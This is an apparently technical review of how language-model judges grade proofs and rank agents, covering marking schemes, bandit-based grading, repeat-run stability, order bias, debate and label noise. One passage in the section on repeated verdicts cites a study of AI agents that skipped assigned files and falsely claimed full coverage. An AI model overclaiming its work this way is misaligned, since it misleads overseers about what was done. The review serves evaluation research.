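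A reference answer gives a grader information that extra steps alone don't. If the three procedures did not use the reference as directly as the single call did, some of the single call's advantage comes from the material in its prompt rather than its simplicity. The ranking also depends on correlation, which would not penalise a method that scored everything two points too high.

### Choosing a strategy for each problem

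*Mixture of Graders* (ICML 2026) tests 13 grading strategies, including the three procedures above, on 1,000 solutions to 500 university-level competition problems and on an olympiad set. Comparison with a reference was again the best single strategy overall, but in 76% of cases a different strategy would have been best for the particular problem.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it depends on choosing the winner after seeing the human mark. If all 13 strategies were equally good on every problem and differed only by luck, each would come closest to the human mark on one problem in 13 on average, ignoring ties. The winner would then differ from the default on 12 out of 13 problems, or 92%, even though a program that chose a strategy in advance could do no better than the default.

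Choosing a strategy this way in hindsight can also make accuracy look very high. If each of the 13 strategies independently gave exactly the right mark one third of the time, at least one would be right on 99.5% of problems. Someone who already knew the right marks could therefore pick a correct strategy almost every time, while choosing beforehand would still give the right mark only a third of the time. Real strategies make overlapping errors, so the gap would be smaller, but the 76% must still include some lucky wins. It also doesn't measure how much better the winning strategy was.

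The fair test is a router, which chooses the strategy before any grading. The router in *Mixture of Graders* is a small language model, ModernBERT-large, trained on the 13 strategies' marks and the human marks. It uses the problem and the reference but not the student's solution, so it can learn which strategies suit which kinds of problem but can't adjust to an unusual proof.

On the university-level problems, the router beat the best fixed strategy with every open-weight judge. The largest reduction in mean squared error was 27.8%, equivalent to about 15% in RMSE. A router trained on one model's solutions also beat the best fixed strategy on another model's solutions. Some of the differences between strategies are therefore predictable. To exploit them, a developer has to run all 13 strategies on problems with human marks, but afterwards needs to run only the strategy the router chooses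 for each new solution.

### Steps that write a marking scheme

Mahdavi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence in favour of a longer procedure. Their single call to Gemini 2.5 Pro was good at recognising complete proofs but almost never gave a mark below 3, even to proofs that had made no progress. They replaced it with five linked calls:

1. Group the known solutions to the problem by approach.
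2. Find the group closest to the proof under evaluation.
3. Break the reference solution into its main ideas.
4. Divide the seven points among those ideas.
5. Look for errors and contradictions with the reference, then give a mark.

A three-step version includes the reference solution but no rubric. Other versions give more points to ideas that are harder to think of, or award points for reaching milestones that a different proof could also reach. The researchers tested these versions on the proofs from the two 2025 olympiads and on 90 proofs of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shortlists. They marked the shortlist proofs on a simpler four-level scale.

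| Grader | 2025 olympiads, MAE | QWK | IMO shortlists, MAE | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, no reference | 2.32 | 0.36 | 1.76 | 0.43 |
| Three steps, reference only | 2.27 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 0.55 |
| Five steps, plain rubric | 1.49 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| Five steps, points by difficulty | 1.33 | 0.72 | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| Five steps, points by milestone | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| Five steps, both | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 0.64 |

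The gains are large, and extra computation doesn't explain them. Mahdavi and colleagues also ran the single-call grader repeatedly, but averaging its marks brought no consistent improvement. Most of the gain came with the rubric. On the 2025 olympiads, adding the reference lowered the error by 0.05 points, and adding a plain rubric lowered it by another 0.78.

The rubric could help because a model works it out in separate steps, or because the final call has it in the prompt. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) used a single grading step and changed only the material given to the model. Six models marked proofs from a set of 435, with or without a reference solution and a marking scheme. The table shows their mean absolute error on the 0–7 scale.

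| Base model | Neither | Reference | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly halved its error in a single call when its prompt included the marking scheme. The same model improved about as much with Mahdavi and colleagues' best five-step version. The two studies used different proofs, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but in both, Gemini improved only a little with a reference alone and a great deal with a marking scheme.

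The steps thus seem to help mostly by producing the scheme. Ma and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write their schemes from reference solutions, and their experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and high-quality. A developer has to generate the scheme only once per problem. In Mahdavi and colleagues' procedure, only the matching and the final marking need to run again for each new proof.

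The scheme makes the graders stricter, but that explains only part of the improvement. Without the reference or the scheme, o3 had an RMSE of 1.90 and gave 0.92 points too much on average. Removing that bias alone would lower the RMSE to 1.66, but with both it was 1.27. The extra material therefore also helped o3 tell better proofs from worse ones.

Ma and colleagues' results probably overstate the value of a marking scheme, because their experts graded with the same schemes the models received. Some of the agreement comes from shared rules about what earns a point. Mahdavi and colleagues' test on the 2025 olympiads doesn't have this problem, since the human graders wrote their own schemes and the model had to derive its rubric independently.

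Once the evaluator had the material, adding more steps helped little. Ma and colleagues also built two staged evaluators, one of which marks a proof, reflects on the mark and then gives a final verdict. But the design they recommend, ProofGrader, runs the single call several times and combines the marks, which lowered o3's error from 0.96 to 0.93.

### A contest between grades

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra steps help when every grader has the same reference and marking scheme. They made 48 flawed proofs by planting errors in the reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts marked the proofs, and their scores agreed with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.76.

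Their evaluator, MABGrader, treats the eight possible marks as rival candidates. The base model first writes a justification for each mark from 0 to 7. The same model then acts as a judge and rates how fair one of the justified marks is, on a scale from 1 to 5. To decide which mark g to examine in round t, a program picks the one with the highest value of

μ_g + c √(2 ln t / N_g)

Here μ_g is the mark's average rating so far, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and N_g is the number of ratings it has received. The second term is large for marks with few ratings, so the program keeps checking them. The constant c sets the weight of this term. The method comes from the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines without wasting too many coins on the others.

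The next table compares 16 rounds of MABGrader with a majority vote over 16 single calls, using ProofGrader's prompt. The column "Votes, bias removed" shows what the votes' RMSE would be after subtracting their average bias from every mark.

| Base model | QWK, votes | QWK, MABGrader | Bias, votes | Bias, MABGrader | RMSE, votes | Votes, bias removed | RMSE, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
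| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.71 | −0.60 | 2.14 | 2.02 | 2.06 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | +2.21 | +0.20 | 2.84 | 1.78 | 2.65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 | +1.33 | +0.34 | 2.41 | 2.01 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | +1.89 | −0.98 | 2.99 | 2.32 | 2.15 |

MABGrader raised agreement for three of the four models. Ospanov and colleagues report a 26.4% improvement over ProofGrader, which is the average of the four relative gains in QWK. Since the material was the same, the procedure must have caused the gain, unless it was chance.

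Much of the improvement seems to come from correcting leniency. The three models that improved had been giving 1.3 to 2.2 points too many, while DeepSeek, which was already too strict, did not improve. Having to defend every mark may lead a model to consider low marks that it would overlook if it just read a fluent proof and named a number. But subtracting a constant from the votes would have lowered the RMSE about as much as MABGrader did for Gemini, and far more for Kimi. Only Qwen's errors would have remained clearly larger than with MABGrader. Finding the right constant would require some proofs with expert marks, which MABGrader doesn't need.

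The vote is also a fairly weak baseline. Ospanov and colleagues used a low randomness setting, so the 16 votes were often similar. MABGrader also appears to need about eight more calls for the justifications. The test covered 48 proofs of six problems, so the results could change noticeably on another contest.

Still, the study shows that the procedure matters as well as the material. Ospanov and colleagues also tested 14 models with and without the reference and the scheme. With 16 votes, adding the material raised QWK by an average of 0.06, while replacing votes with MABGrader raised it by an average of 0.10 on the four models that ran it. Some small models, such as GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B, agreed more with the experts without the material, apparently because they couldn't follow the reference solution. Even with the material, none of the 14 models reached a QWK of 0.70 with single calls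 or votes. Without it, the best model reached 0.53, and MABGrader can't run because it judges each justification against the reference.

### MathArena's jury

Grading practice at MathArena, a mathematics benchmark, has changed quickly. In May 2025, *MathArena* (2025) described automated grading as insufficient for proofs and relied on human experts. For the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) used models for the first round of marking.

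Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem, and the researchers heavily revised most of the schemes. The same model rewrote every proof in a standard format so that style would matter less. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked each proof separately and could run code to check calculations. If their marks were not close, each judge read all three evaluations and marked the proof again. In either case the lowest mark counted, because the researchers had found model judges too generous. People then reviewed every result.

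This table shows the total marks, in percent, for three of the contestants. Each of the three judges' columns gives that judge's result alone.

| Contestant | After human review | Jury | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 85.7 | 80.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 66.1 | 58.9 |

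The jury's totals were within 0.6 points of the reviewed totals, but so were those of GPT-5.4 alone. Taking the lowest mark protected the jury from two lenient members, but it would have made the totals too low if one member had been too severe. On these three contestants, the other two judges added cost without improving accuracy. They did provide some protection against error, since nobody could have known beforehand that GPT-5.4 would be so accurate.

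The reviewed marks aren't an independent check, because the reviewers could read the jury's explanations and, on the two geometry problems, assumed that the jury had found every relevant error. An error that all three judges missed could have survived the review. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of running code, because all three judges could run it.

Dekoninck and colleagues came to think they had underestimated how much the marking schemes mattered. Small wording problems in the schemes often misled the judges and caused much of their disagreement with the human marks. Improving the wording takes an expert's time but no extra model calls.

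MathArena has since retired its proof contests and now prefers tasks that are easier to grade. For research questions with a definite answer, a model compares the final answer with the reference, and it was right on 99.65% of past responses. In another set, models are asked to prove statements known to be false. The judge only has to decide whether the response claims a proof, and it agreed with a human on 95 of 100 responses. When MathArena still needs to check complete proofs, it requires contestants to write them in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer verify every step.

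## Whether the verdict repeats

A grader with 90% accuracy may get the same tenth of the items wrong every time, or a different tenth on each run. Averaging several runs can correct mistakes that change from run to run, but not those that repeat.

Researchers can test a grader's stability, though not its accuracy, by rerunning it, swapping the order of two responses, or checking its verdicts on every pair in a set of responses for cycles. In a cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

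### The same item again

Single-prompt judges usually repeat their verdicts when the question is narrow. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 cases in which an AI agent had reviewed only some of its assigned files, deciding whether the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it or falsely claimed to have covered everything. All eight runs gave the same verdict in 91.1% of cases, and a single verdict matched the most common one 97.7% of the time. *AURA-Eval* (2026) reports similar figures for judges of how agents handle risky situations. With the randomness setting at zero, three runs of the same judge all agreed on 86.6 to 98.8% of items, depending on the judge and the question.

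Results are much less stable for open questions. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) had judges find the step where an agent's work went wrong. Over three runs, the most stable judge named the same step in 19 of 20 cases, and the least stable did so in only five. The least stable judge did no better when answers within three steps of each other counted as the same, so it was picking quite different parts of the work from run to run. The judges based on GPT-6 were mostly stable, while those based on GPT-5.5 and the older o3 were not.

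A judge's total score can stay stable even when many of its individual verdicts change on a rerun. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran the Arena-Hard leaderboard's judge without changing anything, and agreement between runs averaged a kappa of 0.763. Agreement between different judges was lower, with kappas of 0.435 to 0.549. Most of the changes between runs cancel out in a leaderboard score because it adds up many verdicts, but a developer who uses each verdict as a training label gets a different label whenever a verdict changes.

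### Swapping the order in ReIFE

Liu and colleagues measured how well the verdicts from the two orders agreed for all 15 protocols in ReIFE. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, averaged over the 25 open models and four datasets, next to each protocol's accuracy.

| Protocol | Agreement between orders (alpha) | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Judge both orders, then resolve | 0.865 | 66.8 |
| PrePair | 0.550 | 67.9 |
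| One call per aspect | 0.514 | 63.6 |
| List of detailed differences | 0.466 | 62.9 |
| Vote across five protocols | 0.463 | 67.3 |
| Own criteria | 0.460 | 67.1 |
| Own criteria and own reference answer | 0.460 | 67.6 |
| Base prompt | 0.460 | 66.2 |
| Nine votes with chain of thought | 0.452 | 66.2 |
| All aspects in one call | 0.442 | 60.8 |
| Reference answer by GPT-4o | 0.425 | 67.7 |
| Chain of thought | 0.417 | 65.6 |
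| Own reference answer | 0.411 | 67.1 |
| Debate, one round | 0.306 | 62.4 |
| Debate, two rounds | 0.302 | 62.3 |

The top protocol is far more consistent than the rest, but only 0.6 points more accurate than the base prompt. It has the model judge the pair in both orders and write an explanation each time. If the verdicts contradict each other, the model reads both explanations and makes a final decision.

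Most of this procedure's consistency comes from its design, which already judges the responses in both orders. When the tester swaps them, the protocol runs the same two prompts in reverse order. With randomness turned off, those prompts should return the same two verdicts. If the two verdicts agree with each other, the final verdict can't change. Only the call that resolves a contradiction can still depend on the order.

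A rule that involves no judgment would do even better on this test. If a program settled every contradiction by choosing the response that comes first alphabetically, its verdicts would always be the same in both orders, but on the pairs it settled this way it would be no more accurate than a coin flip.

The model did only slightly better than chance when it resolved its own contradictory verdicts. Alpha was 0.417 with chain of thought, which means that about 29% of verdicts changed with the order of the responses, assuming the verdicts favoured each response about equally often. On those pairs, accuracy averaged over both orders is exactly 50%. Resolving the contradictions raised overall accuracy by 1.2 points, so the model must have been right on about 54% of those pairs.

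PrePair gets some of its consistency in a similar way, because it analyzes each response separately and those analyses don't depend on the order of the responses. Using one call per aspect also raised agreement between the two response orders, but lowered accuracy. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, alpha rose from 0.473 with the base prompt to 0.519 while accuracy fell by 11 points, so the models had become more consistent in preferring the wrong response.

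Debate made the verdicts less consistent and less accurate. Across all 15 protocols, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy is only about 0.36.

### Contradictions and cycles

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested newer models for order effects and cycles in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* Their test suite, SAGE, is unrelated to the search-based evaluator of the same name. The suite has 650 questions with six answers each, or 15 pairs of answers per question. The judge sees every pair in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts per question, and it can declare a tie.

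In the easy version, the six answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are much closer in quality. The hard version resembles what a judge does when developers use it to pick the best of several answers from one model.

Their first measure, intra-pair instability (IPI), is the share of pairs on which the two orders give different results:

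IPI = (number of pairs with y_ij ≠ −y_ji) / 15

Here y_ij is 1 if the judge prefers answer i when i comes first, −1 if it prefers j, and 0 for a tie. Choosing among the three options at random would give an IPI of 67%, and always picking the first answer would give 100%. A judge that always declares a tie scores a perfect 0%, so a low IPI doesn't show that a judge can tell good answers from bad ones.

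Their other measure, weak total order violation (TOV), is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and gives the same results in both orders, its IPI is zero but its TOV is 2, because breaking the cycle means changing the verdict on one pair in both orders.

Cycles matter when a developer uses a knockout contest to find the best answer. With this judge, whichever answer sits out the first round wins. If A and B meet first, A beats B and then loses to C. If B and C meet first, B beats C and then loses to A.

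The next table gives the IPI in percent for eight of the 13 models tested. The main prompt requires an explanation before the verdict, and a second version allows only the verdict.

| Judge | Easy, explained | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explained | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7 | 9.5 | 26.9 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5 | 14.2 | 39.6 | 41.3 |
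| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3 | 15.2 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |

According to the paper's abstract, even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. That is accurate for Gemini, but GPT-5-Chat's figure is almost 44%. Some of these inconsistencies do little harm, because a switch between a tie and a narrow win counts as much as a complete reversal. In some difficult cases, the answers being compared may also be equally good.

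Most of the inconsistency probably comes from the order rather than randomness. Feng and colleagues also had a judge assess 800 pairs 20 times each, and a single verdict matched the most common one at least 97% of the time. At that rate, randomness alone would make two verdicts differ on at most about 6% of pairs.

True cycles seem to be much rarer than order effects. On the hard set, fitting the verdicts to a ranking took an average of 4.08 changes per question (the TOV) for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.70 for GPT-5-Chat. Every pair with contradictory verdicts needs at least one change, so TOV is at least 15 times the IPI. That minimum is 3.75 for Gemini and 6.54 for GPT-5-Chat, so few changes are left for cycles to explain. TOV therefore adds little information to the IPI, though it could miss a cycle that disappears when the contradictions are fixed.

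Across the 13 models, the less consistent judges also tended to be less accurate. The IPI had a rank correlation of 0.80 with error rates on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and 0.89 with those on RewardBench 2. Consistency can therefore help in choosing between base models, but it is a poor basis for choosing between protocols, because a protocol can raise consistency without improving the model's judgment.

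### Explanations, panels and debates

Leaving out the explanation made 10 of the 13 judges less consistent on the easy set, but only seven on the hard set. Feng and colleagues suggest that only weak models need an explanation on hard pairs. The results only partly fit that pattern, since GPT-4o mini was one of the least consistent judges with an explanation and improved by more than eight points without one. In ReIFE, which tested older models and didn't allow ties, explanations slightly lowered consistency. The effect seems to depend on the model, so developers would have to measure it for their own judge.

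Panels of three different models were slightly more consistent than their best members. On the hard set, a strong panel lowered the IPI from 25.0% to 24.5%, and a weaker panel lowered it from 41.5% to 40.0%. The weaker panel improved more on the easy set, where the IPI fell from 13.3% to 11.6%. However, a panel needs three times as many calls as a single model.

Debate did much worse. Feng and colleagues used ChatEval with three referees, and with Qwen3-4B, debate raised the IPI from 12.9% to 33.4% on the easy set and from 38.6% to 65.1% on the hard set. The IPI stayed well above the baseline when they used one round instead of two, changed a role or had the referees speak simultaneously.

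On the hard set, Qwen3-30B was more consistent when it explained its verdict in a single call, with an IPI of 41.3%, than when it used debate, which takes more compute and had an IPI of 51.8%. This is the one case where debate appears to help, but only against a baseline of verdicts without explanations, which had an IPI of 64.9%.

One of the transcripts suggests why debates are unstable. The question was about tektites, glassy stones that form when a meteorite hits the Earth. The first referee wrongly stated that nothing linked tektites to the Chicxulub impact and marked down the better answer for mentioning the link. The other two accepted this verdict, and neither questioned the claim in either round. If the first referee happens to make a different claim when the answers are swapped, the debate can end in the opposite verdict.

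### A ranking of agents, run five times

Companies often use judges to decide which version of an agent to release. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) studied this process for customer-service agents. One model plays the customer, a judge scores the conversation, and the version with the higher average score wins. The study compared the judges' rankings with a separate measure of whether the agent had completed the customer's task, which was mostly checked by ordinary software.

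Running a GPT judge five times produced different rankings of the agents. The average rank correlation between two runs was 0.74, and the lowest was 0.52. The correlation with actual task success ranged from 0.24 to 0.59. These reruns probably covered a smaller or more closely matched group of agents than the main experiment, where four judges' rankings of 25 agents correlated with task success at 0.84 to 0.94.

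A second test looks more reassuring. A judge scored 48 conversations three times, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.87. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains this measure for repeated tests of agents:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between items and σ_w² is the variance between repeated scores of the same item. An ICC of 0.87 means 13% of the variance comes from differences between repeated scores. Bodhwani and colleagues cite this result in the main text as evidence that the ranking is stable, but they report the five-run result only in an appendix.

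The ICC also depends on which items are in the test. If repeated scores vary by a standard deviation of 0.2 points and the items differ by 1 point, the ICC is 0.96. If the items differ by only 0.2 points, the same judge has an ICC of 0.5. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) therefore uses the standard deviation of repeated scores on the same item, along with the chance that a rerun gives the same pass or fail verdict.

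Judged scores often vary more because of the agent than because of the judge. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, attributes 5.5 to 37.5% of the variance in judged scores to the judge's randomness and 40.4 to 80.4% to differences between runs of the agent. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, which used written records of agents' work, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that on eight of ten measures, running the agent again changed the score more than judging the same record again. A developer comparing two agents will usually get a more dependable result from extra runs of the agents than from extra verdicts on one run.

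### What happens inside a loop

Two runs of an agentic evaluator can diverge in more places than two runs of a single-prompt judge. A search engine may return different pages on different days. If the model samples its plan, one run may check a date that another ignores. A small early difference can then change every later step. For example, one run may attach a claim to the wrong building and use its searches on that building. An evaluator may also include randomness on purpose. The Evaluation Agent, for instance, flips a coin when tools seem useful for only one of the two texts.

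Differences between runs compound across steps, as errors do. If each of ten independent steps has a 97% chance of giving the same result in two runs, the whole sequence repeats only about 74% of the time, though the verdict will repeat more often.

Other steps reduce variation. Feng and colleagues had the judge write one rubric for each question and use it for all of that question's pairs, which lowered IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0% in relative terms. Without a fixed rubric, a judge may reward detail in one pair and brevity in the next. Running code can also make a verdict more stable, since the same test on the same program normally gives the same result, but this helps less if the evaluator writes new tests each time.

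Saving the plan or the search results would also make reruns agree, but it would preserve any mistakes in them. A saved web page with the wrong number of storeys for the Tower of Pisa would produce the same wrong verdict every time.

### Reruns of whole evaluators

Very few studies rerun a complete agentic evaluator on the same items. Repeat tests of single-prompt judges can be extensive. In *The Stability Trap* (2026), four judges assessed every item in sets of five to 30 repeated runs. The same design is expensive with an agentic evaluator. At 45 calls per pair, as in the Pisa example, 20 runs on 100 pairs would take 90,000 calls.

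The clearest exception comes from *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026). Its evaluator, which runs on Claude Opus 4.5, compares two sets of automatically written tests for an AI agent. It opens the folders, reads the plans and code, and examines records of the agent's work. It then decides which set is better on five criteria, and a weighted sum determines the winner.

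Zhou and colleagues ran this evaluator three times on about 40 comparisons. All three runs agreed on 76.3% of them, and pairs of runs agreed on 84.2% on average. Those figures are lower than most rerun results for single-prompt judges, but the task is also harder. Finding out whether the loop itself added variation would require rerunning a single-prompt judge on the same comparisons.

The evaluator matched the majority of three human experts on 39 of 40 comparisons (97.5%). Whenever three runs disagree, though, at least one of them must be wrong. If the reruns covered the same comparisons, their average accuracy was at most about 92%, so the 97.5% may be partly luck.

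### Random variation and shared bias

Averaging reduces random variation at a predictable rate. If a judge's scores have a constant bias b and a random spread s, the expected squared error of the average of n independent runs is

b² + s²/n

More runs reduce the random variation in a judge's scores but not its systematic error. *RubricAtlas* (2026), which grades research reports written by AI agents, gives realistic values for both. A repeat run suggested a random spread of 4.1 points per report, although the repeat also changed some of the prompt's wording. For the average over 98 reports, the spread falls to 0.42 points. But a second judge scored the reports 8.0 points lower on average, and averaging over more reports doesn't reduce that gap.

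If the stricter judge is right and the other is 8 points too generous, the generous judge's typical error on one report is about 9.0 points with one run and 8.1 when averaged over nine. This bias matters little if the scores are only used to rank agents. Of 36 pairs of agents that the first judge separated by more than a point, only one changed places under the second. The bias would matter a great deal if an agent had to reach a fixed pass mark.

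The five runs in *GAUGE* show the limit for rankings. If a single run has a correlation r with the truth and two runs have a correlation ρ with each other, the average of k runs has a correlation of about

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

With ρ = 0.74, averaging five runs multiplies r by 1.12. A correlation of 0.42 with task success, near the middle of the range that Bodhwani and colleagues found, would rise to 0.47. More runs could not raise it above 0.49, because most of the error is the same in every run.

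Repeating a judgment can cancel a bias if the bias favours different responses in different runs. Position bias does this when the order of the two responses is swapped, so averaging the two orders removes much of it. Repeating the same order doesn't, which may be why nine votes in ReIFE raised alpha only from 0.417 to 0.452. Neither method corrects a preference for long answers.

Using different judges helps only if their biases differ. In *GAUGE*, 87 pairs of agents had success rates less than 10 points apart. The best single judge ranked the worse agent higher in 27 of those pairs, and so did the average of all four judges. Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that the judges make the same mistakes. Mistakes overlapped less in their wider comparison of five signals, which also included a customer-satisfaction score. At least one signal was wrong on 60 of the pairs, but all five were wrong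 on only four.

Some of the shared error may come from the reference. Each agent's measured success rate has a standard error of about three to six points, so the agent with the lower measured rate may be the better one.

Bodhwani and colleagues found that averaging worked less well than letting the judge decline to rank a pair when the gap between the two scores was small enough to be noise. Among close pairs, the error rate fell to 14.8% on those the judge still ranked, but it ranked fewer than half.

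## What agreement with people can measure

Most of the accuracy figures so far measure agreement with reference labels written by people, who make mistakes and may reward a pleasant tone over a correct fact. An evaluator that searches the web may find information the labeller didn't have, and this can lower its score by leading it to disagree with an incorrect label.

### Noise in the labels

Suppose the labels on a set of preference pairs are right with probability r, and a judge is right with probability a. With only two possible verdicts, the judge matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the observed agreement is

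ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

If 90% of the labels are correct (r = 0.90), a judge whose true accuracy is 85% matches 76.5% of the labels by being right and another 1.5% by making the same mistake, or 78% in total. A judge with 95% accuracy matches 86%, so a ten-point gain in accuracy appears as an eight-point gain in agreement. Even a perfect judge would match only 90%. If each judge grades its own random sample, detecting the eight-point gap takes about 2.6 times as many pairs as detecting the ten-point gap with error-free labels, at the same confidence.

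When annotators are right at rate r, each extra point of an evaluator's true accuracy adds only 2r − 1 points of agreement with them. Annotators matched the known answer about 77% of the time on the factual pairs of Findeis and colleagues. At that rate, a ten-point gain in accuracy would raise agreement by about five points.

Researchers who know r can invert the formula to estimate a. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives a more general version for people who make different kinds of error at different rates. This version also requires the assumption that, for a given true answer, the judge's errors are independent of the person's.

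### Errors that judges and labellers share

A long, confident answer can mislead a judge and a labeller alike. If b is the share of pairs on which both are wrong, the observed agreement is

a − (1 − r) + 2b

This equals the first formula when the errors are independent. Agreement understates accuracy if the judge repeats fewer than half of the wrong labels, and overstates it if the judge repeats more. *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges for agents that operate computers, infers that the judges' true accuracy is probably higher than their agreement with imperfect reference checks. That holds only if the judges repeat fewer than half of the checks' mistakes.

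The next table applies the formula to 100 pairs with ten wrong labels.

| Judge | True accuracy | Wrong labels repeated | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge, independent errors | 85% | 1.5 | 78% |
| Plain judge, mostly the labellers' errors | 85% | 8 | 91% |
| Fact-checker, independent errors | 95% | 0.5 | 86% |
| Fact-checker, a few of the labellers' errors | 95% | 2 | 89% |

If the plain judge makes most of the labellers' mistakes and the fact-checker makes only a few, the fact-checker is ten points more accurate, but its agreement with the labellers is two points lower. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking annotated data, treats agreement as possible evidence of either a correct label or a bias that people and models share.

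*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of wrong labels changing which judge scores higher. It compared OpenAI's GPT-6 with JEV, a cheap judge that returns probabilities without written reasoning. On 240 items from HaluEval, where the judge decides whether the supplied evidence supports an answer, JEV matched 87.5% of the labels and GPT-6 matched 86.7%. A member of the team then regraded every item that either judge had missed, without seeing the labels or the verdicts, and an author settled the doubtful cases. They overturned 28 labels, which raised GPT-6 to 98.3% and JEV to 95.8%. The counts imply that JEV had scored higher at first only because it matched four of the 28 wrong labels, while GPT-6 matched none.

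The corrected scores are probably slightly too high. The regrading covered only six of the HaluEval items on which both judges had matched the label, so it would have missed most cases where both judges made the same error as the label.

A judge that disagrees with the label is also often wrong. The same audit examined 15 JudgeBench pairs on which both judges disagreed with the label. It supported the judges on one and the label on four, and was inconclusive on the other ten. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had GPT-5.5 regrade 25 proofs that three cheaper judges had passed and human graders had failed. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human graders on 15.

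### Two panels, two answers

The formulas assume that labellers are trying to measure the same thing as the judge. Narayanan (2026) tested this in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, using 1,600 summaries of news articles, each rated on four criteria by three experts and five crowdworkers. The scores of one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

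The experts' average rating predicted the crowdworkers' ratings just as badly as the judge did, and a judge 64 times the size of the smallest one tested came no closer, so a weak judge doesn't explain the gap. The crowdworkers weren't rating at random, since one crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. Their ratings varied with the article but hardly at all with which system wrote the summary.

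Researchers often check labels by measuring how well labellers agree with each other, and both panels pass that check. So high agreement doesn't mean that r is high, because a whole panel can answer a different question from the one the researcher had in mind. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause of the split. The experts saw each other's first scores before giving their final ones, so the panels differed in procedure as well as expertise.

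### Sorting items by human consensus

Claims that a judge has reached human level often rest on comparing its agreement with a pooled label, such as the majority or median of several people's labels, to the agreement between individual people. This comparison favours the judge. Suppose three labellers and a judge are each right on 90% of pairs, with independent errors. Any two labellers agree on 82% of pairs. The labellers' majority is right on 97.2%, so the judge agrees with it on 87.8%. The judge appears to beat people by almost six points, although it is only as accurate as each of them.

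He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, correct for this with a matched human baseline. They hold out each human rater in turn and compare that person's scores with the median of the other raters' scores. They also sort the items into three groups by how much the raters agreed. The items come from software engineering and include commit messages, which are programmers' descriptions of changes to their code.

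| Material | Items | Raters | High consensus | Partial | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries | 1,163 | 3 | All give the same score | Two do | All differ |
| Commit messages | 400 | 6 | All give the same score | Scores within one point | Scores two or more points apart |
| Code readability | 124 | 9 | At least five match the median | Three or four do | Fewer than three do |

The low-consensus group contains 3 to 12% of the code summaries, depending on the criterion and the programming language, but 45 to 50% of the commit messages. A single score for all the commit messages therefore mixes clear cases with many disputed ones.

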